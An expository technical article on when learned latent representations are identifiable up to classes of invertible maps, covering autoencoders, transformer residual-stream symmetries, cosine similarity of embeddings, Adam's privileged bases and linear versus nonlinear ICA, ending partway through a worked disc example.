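# Identifiability of learned latent spaces up to invertible reparameterisation, and the comparison of independently trained representations

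## Latent spaces and what it means to identify them

A neural network processes an input in stages, and between stages it represents the input as a list of numbers called a latent vector (also a latent, or a representation). The vectors that a model assigns to its inputs make up its latent space. Researchers study latent spaces to learn what information a network extracts from its data, such as whether one coordinate follows the size of an object or whether sentences with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Identifiability is the question of how far the data and the training objective determine these vectors. In most models they do so only partly. Two copies of a model trained with different seeds (the seed sets a run's random choices, such as initial weights and data order) may make the same predictions from quite different internal vectors.

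### An autoencoder for images of a disc

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The encoder E maps an image x to a short latent vector E(x), and the decoder D maps that vector back to an image. Training adjusts both parts to bring D(E(x)) close to x, usually by minimising the squared error summed over the pixels.

Suppose every image shows one white disc of fixed size on a black square, and only the disc's position varies. Two numbers are then enough to specify an image. The encoder could output the horizontal position a and the vertical position b of the disc's centre, measured from the lower left corner. It could equally output the centre's distance and angle from that corner. Each pair determines the other, so a decoder that takes distance and angle can produce exactly the same images as one that takes a and b.

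The same holds for any invertible map h of the latent space. If we apply h after the encoder and its inverse h⁻¹ before the decoder, the reconstruction becomes D(h⁻¹(h(E(x)))) = D(E(x)), so the loss is unchanged. Such a map is called a reparameterisation. The reparameterisations that leave a model's predictions unchanged form its gauge freedom, a term from physics, and choosing one of them is called fixing the gauge. The only requirement is that the encoder and decoder are flexible enough to express the altered pair.

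Newson, Gousseau and colleagues (2019), in *Processing Simple Geometric Attributes with Autoencoders*, trained a real autoencoder with a single latent number on a still simpler case: 3,000 images of centred discs, 64 pixels on a side, that varied only in radius. The network reconstructed the discs well, but its latent appeared to follow their area, although the images came from randomly drawn radii. Area and radius carry the same information about a disc, but they give different distances between discs. Increasing the radius from 5 to 10 adds 75π to the area, while increasing it from 25 to 30 adds 275π, so equal steps in radius are very unequal steps in this latent space.

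The state of a physical system can also be described in different coordinates. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, trained networks on video of moving objects, estimated how many variables each system needed, and then compressed the latents to that number. For a double pendulum, which has four state variables (two angles and two angular velocities), the estimate was 4.7, according to Columbia Engineering (2022). Two of the learned variables loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no good match. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but a different set.

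### From unique parameters to unique representations

Statisticians defined identifiability long before the problem arose in neural networks. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ. The model is identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions, that is, if P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates this with two coins. The first lands heads with unknown probability θ, and we can estimate θ from enough flips. The second is a computer program that draws a hidden number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. Only the ratio μ/σ affects the chance of heads, which is about 84% both when μ = σ = 1 and when μ = σ = 2. No number of flips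 can distinguish these two settings, whatever the estimation method, because the model gives both the same distribution.

Still, the flips determine the ratio of μ to σ, so the second coin is identifiable up to a common rescaling of the two. This weaker kind of identifiability is the useful one for neural networks. Let G be a class of invertible maps from the latent space to itself. A representation is identifiable up to G if, for any two optimal solutions with encoders f and f′, some map h in G satisfies f(x) = h(f′(x)) for essentially every input x. G must be a group, meaning that it contains the inverse of each of its maps and the composition of any two, because otherwise "the same up to G" would not be a consistent notion of sameness.

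*Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) defines an indeterminacy transformation as a map h that turns one optimal solution into another. The paper shows that in a generative model, where the decoder produces data from random latents, this map always runs one solution's decoder forwards and then the other's backwards. It also points out that identifiability describes the limit of infinite data. Real training runs on finite data stop near an optimum, so *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) adds a tolerance ε to the definition and proves results for representations that agree up to G and a small error.

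### Classes of maps, from largest to smallest

What it means to identify a latent space depends on G. Four classes recur, each containing the next, and a fifth fits only partly into this sequence. The table shows how each class could transform the disc latents (a, b).

| Class | (a, b) may become | What a reader may still conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth invertible maps | distance and angle from the corner | Information content and number of dimensions only |
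| Invertible linear maps | (a + b, 3b) | Linear separability, subspaces, equality of displacements |
| Orthogonal maps | ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2) | Also distances and angles |
| Signed permutations | (b, −a) | Also individual axes, apart from order and sign |
| Coordinate-wise maps with reordering | (b², log a) | Which factor each axis follows, but not distances or linear separability |

General deep latent variable models generate data by passing random latents through a flexible decoder. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) states that their latents are determined only up to an arbitrary smooth invertible map. Such maps preserve very little structure. A reader can still say that the latents contain the disc's position, meaning that some sufficiently flexible function recovers it, and that two numbers are enough to represent it. Even visible clusters are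 unreliable evidence, since a smooth map can stretch a dense region and squeeze the gap beside it.

Invertible linear maps preserve much more structure. If a weight vector w separates two groups of latents by the sign of w·z + c, and a matrix A transforms every latent z into Az, then the weight vector A⁻ᵀw (A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed) separates the transformed latents in the same way, with the same c. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the latents, can therefore do equally well on either set. If moving the disc five pixels to the right adds the same vector to the latent wherever the disc starts, that remains true after the map. Angles and lengths generally change, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) notes.

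Orthogonal maps, which are rotations possibly combined with a reflection, preserve all lengths and angles. If a latent space is identified up to an orthogonal map, a reader can therefore determine which inputs are nearest neighbours and whether two directions are perpendicular. The reader cannot attach meaning to "latent 1", however, because a rotation can bring any direction onto the first axis. The axes themselves become meaningful when the space is identified up to a signed permutation, which can only reorder the axes and flip their signs. The remaining freedom is hard to object to because, as Nelson and colleagues remark, there is no reasonable way to specify whether an object's horizontal position should run from left to right or from right to left.

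Adding a shift by a constant vector to a linear map gives an affine map, and researchers usually subtract the mean to remove this freedom. Combining orthogonal maps with uniform scaling gives a class between the orthogonal and linear classes, because these maps preserve angles and ratios of distances but can change distances.

The linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder are plain matrices, shows how the training objective can narrow the set of maps that leave the latents undetermined. Kunin (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, starts from the plain reconstruction loss, which leaves the latents free up to any invertible linear map. Adding a penalty on the size of the weights reduces this to orthogonal maps, which, unlike general linear maps, leave the squared size of both matrices unchanged. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components,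 eventually* (2020) penalises each latent coordinate with a different strength, which removes the rotations as well and leaves only the signs free.

Coordinate-wise maps do not fit into this order. They transform each latent by its own invertible function and may reorder the results, so each learned coordinate depends on a single original one, Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z*ₖ). Squaring every coordinate is a coordinate-wise map but not a linear one, whereas a 45-degree rotation is linear but mixes the coordinates. The two classes share only reordering with rescaling. Squaring a and b turns a straight boundary such as a + b = 1 into a curve, so linear separability is lost even though every axis keeps its meaning. Nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from an unknown nonlinear mixture, usually aims to identify the latents up to coordinate-wise maps. *A Dialogue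 between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes a weaker version for groups of coordinates, in which a block of latents corresponds to a block of true variables and the maps may mix freely within the block.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) notes that proving a smaller class generally requires stronger assumptions, which may be false of the data or the model at hand.

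### Statistical and structural identifiability

Nelson and colleagues call the property discussed so far statistical identifiability, meaning that separate runs on the same training problem reach the same representation up to the stated class G. Structural identifiability instead compares each solution with the variables u that generated the data. It requires that for every optimal encoder f, some map h in G satisfies h(f(x)) = u(x), exactly or within a tolerance. In the exact case, two encoders that both match u up to G must match each other up to G, so structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, but the converse is false.

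Their example of the failure is mis-specified regression, in which the data come from y = x² plus noise, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model is a straight line fitted by least squares. Given enough data, every fit returns y = x − 1/6, a stable answer that is not the function that produced the data.

Training runs can also agree on latents that don't match the factors behind the data. Suppose the discs vary in size and brightness, larger discs tend to be brighter, and both quantities are scaled to the same variance. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in decreasing order of variance, returns the sum of size and brightness first and their difference second, however strong the correlation is. Every run gives these two axes up to sign, and neither is size or brightness. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) states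 more generally that PCA can recover the original components only if they are uncorrelated and lie along orthogonal directions. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that the latents match the factors behind the data, though it is good evidence about the training procedure.

The true factors can also be hard to specify. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit with a resistor, where sensors respond to temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so the four quantities have only two degrees of freedom. A representation with all four is valid, and so is one with only temperature and current. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats ground-truth variables as reference points for stating which distinctions an observer can recover,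 without assuming that they exist independently in the data. Under this reading, which seems safer, a structural result means that a model recovers the variables someone has named, given assumptions about how those variables produce the data.

### Weights and representations

Non-unique weights differ from non-unique representations, though the two are easily confused. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer of the disc encoder, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the weight matrices and the order of the hidden layer's values, but the encoder's output stays the same for every image. Unique weights would guarantee a unique representation, since the weights determine the representation, but a network can have many equivalent weight settings and still only one set of latents at the layer of interest.

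It matters which layer the representation comes from. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for every token, and the dot product of a query with a key helps determine how much information passes between two tokens. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, consider multiplying the query weights by an invertible matrix Λ and the key weights by Λ⁻ᵀ. In ordinary dot-product attention, this leaves all the dot products unchanged, along with the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. But the queries and keys themselves change by an arbitrary invertible linear map, which can alter their lengths and the angles between them.

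### What interpretability claims presuppose

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internals, and its typical claims concern a neuron, a direction or a distance. Such a claim holds beyond one training run only if it is preserved by every map that could relate the latent spaces of different runs. "This neuron responds to curves" requires those maps to be something like signed permutations or coordinate-wise maps. "These two concepts have perpendicular directions" requires orthogonal maps, with or without uniform scaling. "A linear probe can recover the topic" remains true under any invertible linear map. In Xi and Bloem-Reddy's general test, a task has a well-defined answer if its output is the same for every solution that fits the data equally well. Even in a model with a large gauge freedom, some questions can have well-defined answers while others do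 not.

Yao and colleagues apply similar reasoning to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory in language models by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two weight settings related by Λ compute the same function when all keys are kept, but the cosines between their keys can differ, so KeyDiff may discard the keys of different tokens in each. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that KeyDiff works, but they argue that these cosines cannot by themselves explain why it works, because they are not a property of the function the model computes.

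Yao and colleagues accept that training returns one particular set of weights, and that the geometry of those weights is a fact about the network someone will use. An engineer editing that network can work with its neurons and angles as they are, provided the edit is applied to the same copy. But attributing the geometry to the architecture, the dataset or language models in general is a claim about other training runs. It needs evidence from those runs that the reported neuron, direction or distance is stable across seeds, up to a class of maps that preserves it.

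## How the rest of a network absorbs a change of latent coordinates

The disc autoencoder can switch its latent coordinates from horizontal and vertical position to distance and angle because its decoder can change to match. The same change is possible at any layer of any network. Let f be the part of the network that maps an input x to the latent vector, and g the part that maps the latent vector to the output. Depending on the layer, g may be a single matrix or dozens of layers. If h is an invertible map, replacing f with h∘f and g with g∘h⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input, so comparing outputs on any test set cannot distinguish the two networks.

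Often g starts by multiplying the latent z by a matrix W. If an invertible linear map changes z to Az, only W has to change, to WA⁻¹, because WA⁻¹Az = Wz. The rest of g then receives the same input as before.

To keep a network's outputs the same, the latents and the weights applied to them must change together. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, rotated the layer-12 vectors of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The total squared difference from the original vectors was about 700,000, although a matching rotation of the weights applied to them would have kept every output the same. In the opposite test, Han restored a corrupted language model's internal vectors until they almost matched the original's, apart from rotation and uniform scaling. The model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts text, was still 100 to 10,000 times worse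 than the original's.

### What changes and what does not

A reparameterisation changes most measurements made directly on the latents. For example, if three discs have radii 5, 10 and 14, the nearest neighbour of the middle disc depends on which latent is used. It is the large disc if the latent is the radius, at a distance of 4 rather than 5, but the small disc if the latent is the area, at a distance of 75π rather than 96π.

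Changing coordinates also changes densities. If the training radii are spread evenly between 5 and 30, their areas are six times as dense at the small end as at the large end. In general, the density at h(z) is the old density at z divided by |det J(z)|, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of h. A crowded region in a latent space may come from the choice of coordinates rather than the data. With more than one latent dimension, h can also change the axes, the lengths of vectors and the angles between them.

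The predictions and the information content stay the same, although recovering a quantity from h(z) may take a more complicated function than recovering it from z.

### Cosine similarity under rescaling

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is a popular measure of their similarity, but a very simple map can change it to almost any value. Suppose a model's embeddings (its latent vectors for items such as words or films) are (1, 1) for one item and (1, −1) for another. Their dot product is 0, so their cosine is 0. A read-out with weights (2, 3) gives the first item a score of 5 and the second −1.

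If we shrink the second coordinate tenfold and enlarge its read-out weight tenfold, the embeddings become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the weights become (2, 30), and the scores are still 5 and −1. But the cosine between the embeddings becomes 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98. If we shrink the first coordinate instead, it becomes about −0.98. Multiplying the second coordinate by any positive s gives a cosine of (1 − s²)/(1 + s²), which takes every value strictly between −1 and 1 as s varies.

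In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) found the same arbitrariness in matrix factorisation, a standard method for recommender systems. The data form a table X with one row per user and one column per item. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where A and B each have one row of k numbers per item. Row i of B is the embedding of item i, and a user's embedding is the sum of the rows of A for the items that user has consumed. The model predicts with the dot product of the two embeddings, but engineers often compare items by the cosine between their rows of B.

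Whether those cosines mean anything depends on the penalty that training adds to the squared error. Steck and colleagues compare two common choices, where ‖·‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix:

- λ‖ABᵀ‖², which penalises the product;
- λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), which penalises the user and item embeddings separately.

When the penalty is on the product ABᵀ, the objective depends on the embedding matrices A and B only through that product. Its value stays the same if we multiply any column of A by a nonzero number d and divide the same column of B by d, or if we apply the same rotation to both sets of embeddings. Combining these rescalings and rotations gives every invertible linear map, so the cosines between item embeddings are arbitrary.

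With separate penalties, the same rescaling changes that coordinate's share of the penalty to d²‖p‖² + ‖b‖²/d², where p and b are its columns in XA and B. The only positive d that minimises this sum gives the two columns equal length. The penalties still allow rotations, as they did when Kunin penalised the weights of a linear autoencoder, but these leave cosines unchanged.

The arbitrariness can be extreme when there are as many latent dimensions as items. Steck and colleagues show that the product penalty then has an optimal solution in which any two different items have cosine similarity 0. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, with 50 latent dimensions, three moderate rescalings of one solution gave very different patterns of item similarity.

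Separate penalties make the scaling unique, but earlier experiments found that the product penalty predicts held-out data better. Steck and colleagues also leave open whether the unique scaling gives the best measure of similarity in meaning. One alternative they suggest is comparing rows of the predicted table XABᵀ, which no reparameterisation changes.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the fault lies with the training objective rather than the cosine, and recommends fixing every item embedding's length at 1 during training. Normalising afterwards does not help, because the trained embeddings already have an arbitrary scaling. The paper's proof that the constraint rules out every rescaling has a gap, as the two embeddings above show. Dividing both by √2 gives them length 1. Multiplying their first coordinates by √1.5 and their second coordinates by √0.5 then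 leaves both lengths at 1 but changes their cosine from 0 to 0.5. The practical advice still seems sound, because when there are far more items than dimensions, a rescaling can preserve all their lengths only for special arrangements of the embeddings.

### The exact freedom in a transformer

In a transformer, every layer reads the residual stream through one set of matrices and adds its result back through another. If we rotate the stream, replacing each vector x by Qx, we can compensate by multiplying every reading matrix by Qᵀ on the right and every writing matrix, including the token embedding matrix, by Q on the left. Each layer then computes the same internal values as before and adds Q times its old contribution. The stream stays rotated until the final read-out matrix undoes the rotation. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rotation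 cancels before it reaches the nonlinear functions inside the layers, so they don't prevent this compensation.

If a transformer did nothing else to the stream, any invertible matrix could replace Q. But it also normalises the stream, usually just before each layer uses it, and the type of normalisation determines which maps remain possible.

RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent language models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Most models then multiply each coordinate by a learned number called its gain. Without gains, RMSNorm commutes with any rotation. A rotation preserves length and hence the root mean square, so normalising Qx gives Q times the normalised x. A map that stretches some directions more than others changes the length by a factor that depends on x, and no fixed matrix further on can undo that. (Uniform scaling of the whole stream is harmless, because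 the normalisation removes it.)

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this rotation invariance for whole transformers and used it to compress them. They rotate the residual stream onto its principal components, which leaves the model's output unchanged, and then delete the coordinates with the least variance. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its zero-shot performance.

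Per-coordinate gains limit which changes of coordinates the network can absorb. If a stream has two coordinates with gains of 1 and 2, rotating it by 45 degrees would require replacing the gains with the matrix Q diag(1, 2) Qᵀ, where Q is the rotation matrix. This matrix has 1.5 on its diagonal and −0.5 off it, and per-coordinate gains cannot produce the off-diagonal entries. The network can absorb a swap of the two coordinates if the gains are swapped too. Flipping a coordinate's sign requires no change to the gains, because the result is the same whether the flip comes before or after multiplying by the gain.

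*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that signed permutations are the only orthogonal maps of the residual stream that preserve an RMSNorm transformer's function when the gains are kept as separate parameters. This holds if no two coordinates have equal gains in every normalisation layer. Sweeney checked the stored gains of five public models and found no such pair, although many coordinates shared a gain within a single layer.

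This limit depends on how a model stores its weights. Ashkboos and colleagues multiply the gains into the matrices that follow them, which restores the freedom to apply any rotation. The result is still an RMSNorm transformer, with all gains equal to 1. So the function a model computes determines its residual stream at best up to rotation, and signed permutations are the right class only if the stored gains stay in place.

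LayerNorm, an older normalisation, subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling them. Reordering the coordinates leaves their mean unchanged, and flipping all the signs flips the sign of the mean, so either change gives the same result before or after the subtraction. Flipping only some of the signs does not. For example, centring (3, 1) gives (1, −1), and then flipping the second sign gives (1, 1). Flipping the second sign first gives (3, −1), which centres to (2, −2). LayerNorm therefore still allows permutations and a flip of all the signs together, which is the second half of Sweeney's theorem. Ashkboos and colleagues can recover the rotations here too, by building the mean subtraction into the preceding matrices.

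Sweeney tested the theorem on seven trained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Random signed permutations (or plain permutations, for the two models with LayerNorm) changed no output score by more than 0.00013, about the size of rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed a score by 105.8. These tests confirm that the permitted maps preserve the model's outputs and that one forbidden kind does not, but only the proof shows that no larger set of maps would work. The theorem covers only deliberate rewrites of a single model. Two models from separate training runs compute different functions, and nothing guarantees that a signed permutation relates them.

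Besides the queries and keys that Yao and colleagues consider, each attention head computes a value vector for every token, which an output matrix writes to the stream. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes that any invertible linear map can be applied to a head's values, because the output matrix can undo it. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) adds that rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating its query and key, generally restrict the query–key freedom.

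### What restricts the freedom in practice

As in the autoencoder, the network can absorb a change of latent coordinates only if it is flexible enough to express both the altered map into the latent space and the altered map out of it. A decoder with limited capacity cannot undo every change. For example, a single matrix can compute a + b from a disc's horizontal position a and vertical position b, but not from its distance r and angle θ, because the sum becomes r cos θ + r sin θ, which is not linear in r and θ. A transformer's layers read its latent vectors through linear maps, so it can absorb only linear changes of coordinates, while a deep, flexible decoder can absorb far more.

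Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, narrows the choice of coordinates further. In the cosine example, the rescaled read-out weights (2, 30) have a squared length of 904, against 13 for (2, 3), so a penalty on them would be lower at the original scale. The learned scale therefore reflects the penalty as much as the data. Rotations again make no difference to the penalty, as *Do Words Matter?* (2026) shows for a classifier on image and text embeddings.

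If an elementwise nonlinearity such as ReLU acts directly on the latent, the rest of the network cannot absorb most rotations. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). In general, the network can absorb only reordering and positive rescaling of a ReLU layer's hidden units. A layer has a privileged basis if its coordinate axes differ systematically from other directions, and ReLU gives its layer one by construction.

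### Privileged bases in the residual stream

A few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than the others, even though its axes should be unremarkable because no elementwise nonlinearity acts on it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. They used kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If the model represented its features in random directions, the coordinates of a latent vector would look like draws from a Gaussian, which has kurtosis 3. The measured values were far higher, but dropped to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the vectors.

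They then tested the possible causes one at a time. Replacing LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that has a single shared gain left the tails at least as heavy. Rotating the weights of the trained model hardly changed its loss, which is evidence against rounding errors in the forward pass as the cause. They also trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These performed as well as the original, so a transformer does not need special axes. When all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates used inside the layers and vanished from the stream. When every read and write had its own rotation, the tails almost disappeared everywhere.

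Adam, the optimiser that trains most language models, moves in a direction that depends on the coordinates used to store the weights. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, the result is roughly the sign of each weight's gradient. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), gradient descent moves along (3, 1), while Adam moves along (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (√2, 2√2). Adam again moves along (1, 1), but this is now the direction (1, 0) in the old coordinates.

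Elhage and colleagues identified Adam as the cause only provisionally, because they had reached that conclusion by elimination. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested it directly by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories to the same loss, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which needed about 16 times as many steps. The experiment isolates the effect of the optimiser, but only in one small model. Caples and Neuhaus acknowledge that it is still unclear how Adam's steps align features with the axes.

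### Symmetries of the function and symmetries of training

The absorption argument concerns the function a network computes, so Adam's behaviour does not contradict it. A change of coordinates with its compensation, ρ, is a symmetry of that function if the weights ρ(θ) and θ give the same outputs, and hence the same loss, L(ρ(θ)) = L(θ). Training preserves the symmetry if a run that starts from ρ(θ₀) instead of θ₀ arrives at ρ(θₜ) instead of θₜ after every step t. Gradient descent preserves rotation symmetries because rotating the weights rotates the gradient with them. Adam preserves only signed permutations, because it squares each entry of the gradient separately. Changing an entry's sign leaves its square unchanged, and reordering the entries reorders their squares in the same way.

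Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this with pairs of transformers that began as the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The two remained equivalent up to rounding error when trained with gradient descent, but diverged at the first step with Adam. Such a rotation cancels in the matrices that determine attention scores, yet by the end of training with Adam these matrices differed by 56%, and the two transformers no longer computed the same function.

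Optimisers that treat coordinates separately can also find worse solutions. Singh tested nine optimisers on recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. The four that respect rotations all recovered it more accurately than the five that treat coordinates separately. Making Adam share its squared-gradient averages across coordinates lowered its error from 0.57 to 0.20, which suggests that coordinate-wise scaling is the main cause. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) reports that even a small rotation of the data changes which linear classifier Adam finds.

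These results suggest that Adam makes the axes of the residual stream meaningful but not reproducible across training runs. If the initial weights come from a distribution that is symmetric under signed permutations, as independent draws centred on zero are, then in an RMSNorm model every signed reordering of the final stream is equally likely. Two seeds may both produce a coordinate with extreme values, but there is no reason to expect its index or sign to match.

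Newer optimisers may weaken even this preference for the axes. In Singh's analysis, Muon, which updates whole matrices at once, is among the optimisers that respect rotations. But *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers often update the embedding and output matrices with Adam-style methods instead. Those matrices write to and read from the residual stream directly, so some alignment with the axes may remain in models otherwise trained with Muon.

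## Why statistical independence does not fix a nonlinear latent space

A training objective can also constrain the latents directly, commonly by requiring them to be statistically independent. Their joint density must then equal the product of their individual densities, so knowing one latent gives no information about the others. Suppose the discs' horizontal position a and vertical position b are independent, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The discs' distance and angle from the lower left corner are then dependent, because a disc at the largest possible distance, √2, must lie at 45 degrees. The constraint therefore rules out distance and angle as the latents. Independence is enough to recover independent sources from linear mixtures, with one exception, but not from nonlinear ones.

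### Separating linear mixtures

Linear ICA assumes that the data are x = As, where s is a vector of independent sources and A is an invertible matrix, both unknown. In a standard example, several microphones in a room each record a different weighted sum of the same voices. Doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves the data unchanged, so researchers fix the variance of every source at 1. They also fix its mean at 0.

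The first step is usually whitening, which multiplies the data by a matrix V that makes the coordinates uncorrelated, with variance 1. The sources already have this property, so VA, the matrix that relates them to the whitened data, must be orthogonal. In *Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001) describe whitening as half of the solution, because it reduces the n² unknown entries of A to n(n − 1)/2 unknown angles. For two sources, one angle remains, and correlations cannot determine it because white data stay white under any rotation.

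Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, and it usually determines the angle of rotation. If two sources have uniform distributions, their joint distribution fills a square, and whitening a mixture of them gives the same square, rotated. At 45 degrees, the first coordinate reaches its maximum only at a corner, where the second must be 0, so the two are dependent. The coordinates are independent only when the sides of the square line up with the axes, which leaves only quarter turns and reflections undetermined.

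Algorithms can find the correct angle by looking for the least Gaussian directions, because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a Gaussian than its parts are. For example, a uniform source has kurtosis 1.8, and the sum of two independent uniform sources with equal variance has kurtosis 2.4, closer to the Gaussian value of 3.

Comon proved in 1994 the general result that linear ICA is identifiable up to reordering and rescaling if at most one source is Gaussian, as restated in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022). Fixing the variances at 1 leaves only signed permutations. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) traces the result to earlier theorems about the Gaussian distribution, including those of Darmois (1953) and Skitovich (1954).

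### Why Gaussian sources are the exception

The joint density of two independent standard Gaussians is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so any rotation leaves it unchanged. Requiring independence adds nothing to whitening in this case, because jointly Gaussian variables are independent whenever they are uncorrelated.

The 2023 review by Hyvärinen and colleagues gives a short proof that no other distribution causes this problem, provided the source densities are smooth. For two sources, it takes only a few lines. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the logarithms of the source densities, and let y₁ and y₂ be the sources after rotation by an angle θ. If y₁ and y₂ are independent, their joint log density is a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so its mixed second derivative is zero. Calculating that derivative gives

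sin θ cos θ (ℓ₁″(s₁) − ℓ₂″(s₂)) = 0 for all s₁ and s₂.

Either θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only reorders the sources and flips signs, or ℓ₁″ and ℓ₂″ both equal the same constant. In the second case both log densities are quadratic, so both sources are Gaussian. A single Gaussian source doesn't prevent recovery, because the second derivative for the other source still varies. If several sources are Gaussian, ICA can still recover the non-Gaussian ones, but it returns arbitrary mixtures of the Gaussian ones.

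Forré proves that the sources remain identifiable even with Gaussian noise in the data, as long as no source contains an independent Gaussian part. Otherwise, it would be impossible to tell from the data whether that part belonged to the source or to the noise.

### The Darmois construction

Nonlinear ICA replaces the matrix A with an unknown smooth invertible function f, so that x = f(s). If independence still determined the sources, then any encoder with independent outputs would recover them, apart from their order and a separate rescaling of each. But in 1952 Darmois described a recipe that produces independent outputs from any data with a density. For two observed variables it has two steps:

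1. The first code is u₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), the cumulative distribution of the first variable. It is the share of data points whose first coordinate is at most x₁.
2. The second code is u₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁), the conditional cumulative distribution of the second variable. It is the share of points with second coordinate at most x₂, among only those with the same x₁.

With more variables, each new code conditions on all the earlier ones. Hyvärinen and colleagues' textbook compares this to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes a set of vectors perpendicular one at a time.

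The first code is a rank, so it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For example, a tenth of the data has a first code below 0.1. The second code is a rank among the points that share a value of x₁, so it is uniform within every such group. Because its distribution is the same for every value of x₁, it is independent of x₁ and of the first code.

Take two standard Gaussian variables with correlation 0.8, and write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Given x₁, the second variable is Gaussian with mean 0.8x₁ and standard deviation 0.6, so the codes are

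u₁ = Φ(x₁), u₂ = Φ((x₂ − 0.8x₁)/0.6).

For the point (1, 0), this gives the code (Φ(1), Φ(−1.33)) = (0.84, 0.09). Starting from x₂ instead gives (Φ(0), Φ(1.67)) = (0.50, 0.95). The two representations give the same data point different codes, although both have independent, uniform coordinates and neither loses any information.

The two codings also mix each other's coordinates. If the point moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1), only the second coordinate changes in the first coding, from 0.09 to 0.63, while both coordinates change in the other coding, from (0.50, 0.95) to (0.84, 0.63).

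*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that if independence were the only criterion, any observed variable could count as one of the independent components, which is absurd. A single microphone's recording of two voices would qualify, because one can always construct a second component that is independent of it.

### Infinitely many independent codes

With Gaussian data, changing the order of the variables produces only the ambiguity that linear ICA already has for Gaussian sources. If we apply Φ⁻¹ to every code in the example, the two representations of the point (1, 0) become (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67). These vectors have the same length, and a single orthogonal map relates the two transformed representations at every point.

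The discs show that non-Gaussian sources do not help once the mixing is nonlinear. Their positions a and b are uniform, so linear ICA would recover them from any invertible linear mixture. But we can also transform the data before applying the Darmois recipe, for example to distance and angle from the corner, and start from the distance. The first code is then the share of the square that lies closer to the corner than the disc's centre. The second is the share of the arc at that distance, within the square, that lies below the disc. For a distance r of at most 1 and an angle θ in degrees, the codes are πr²/4 and θ/90.

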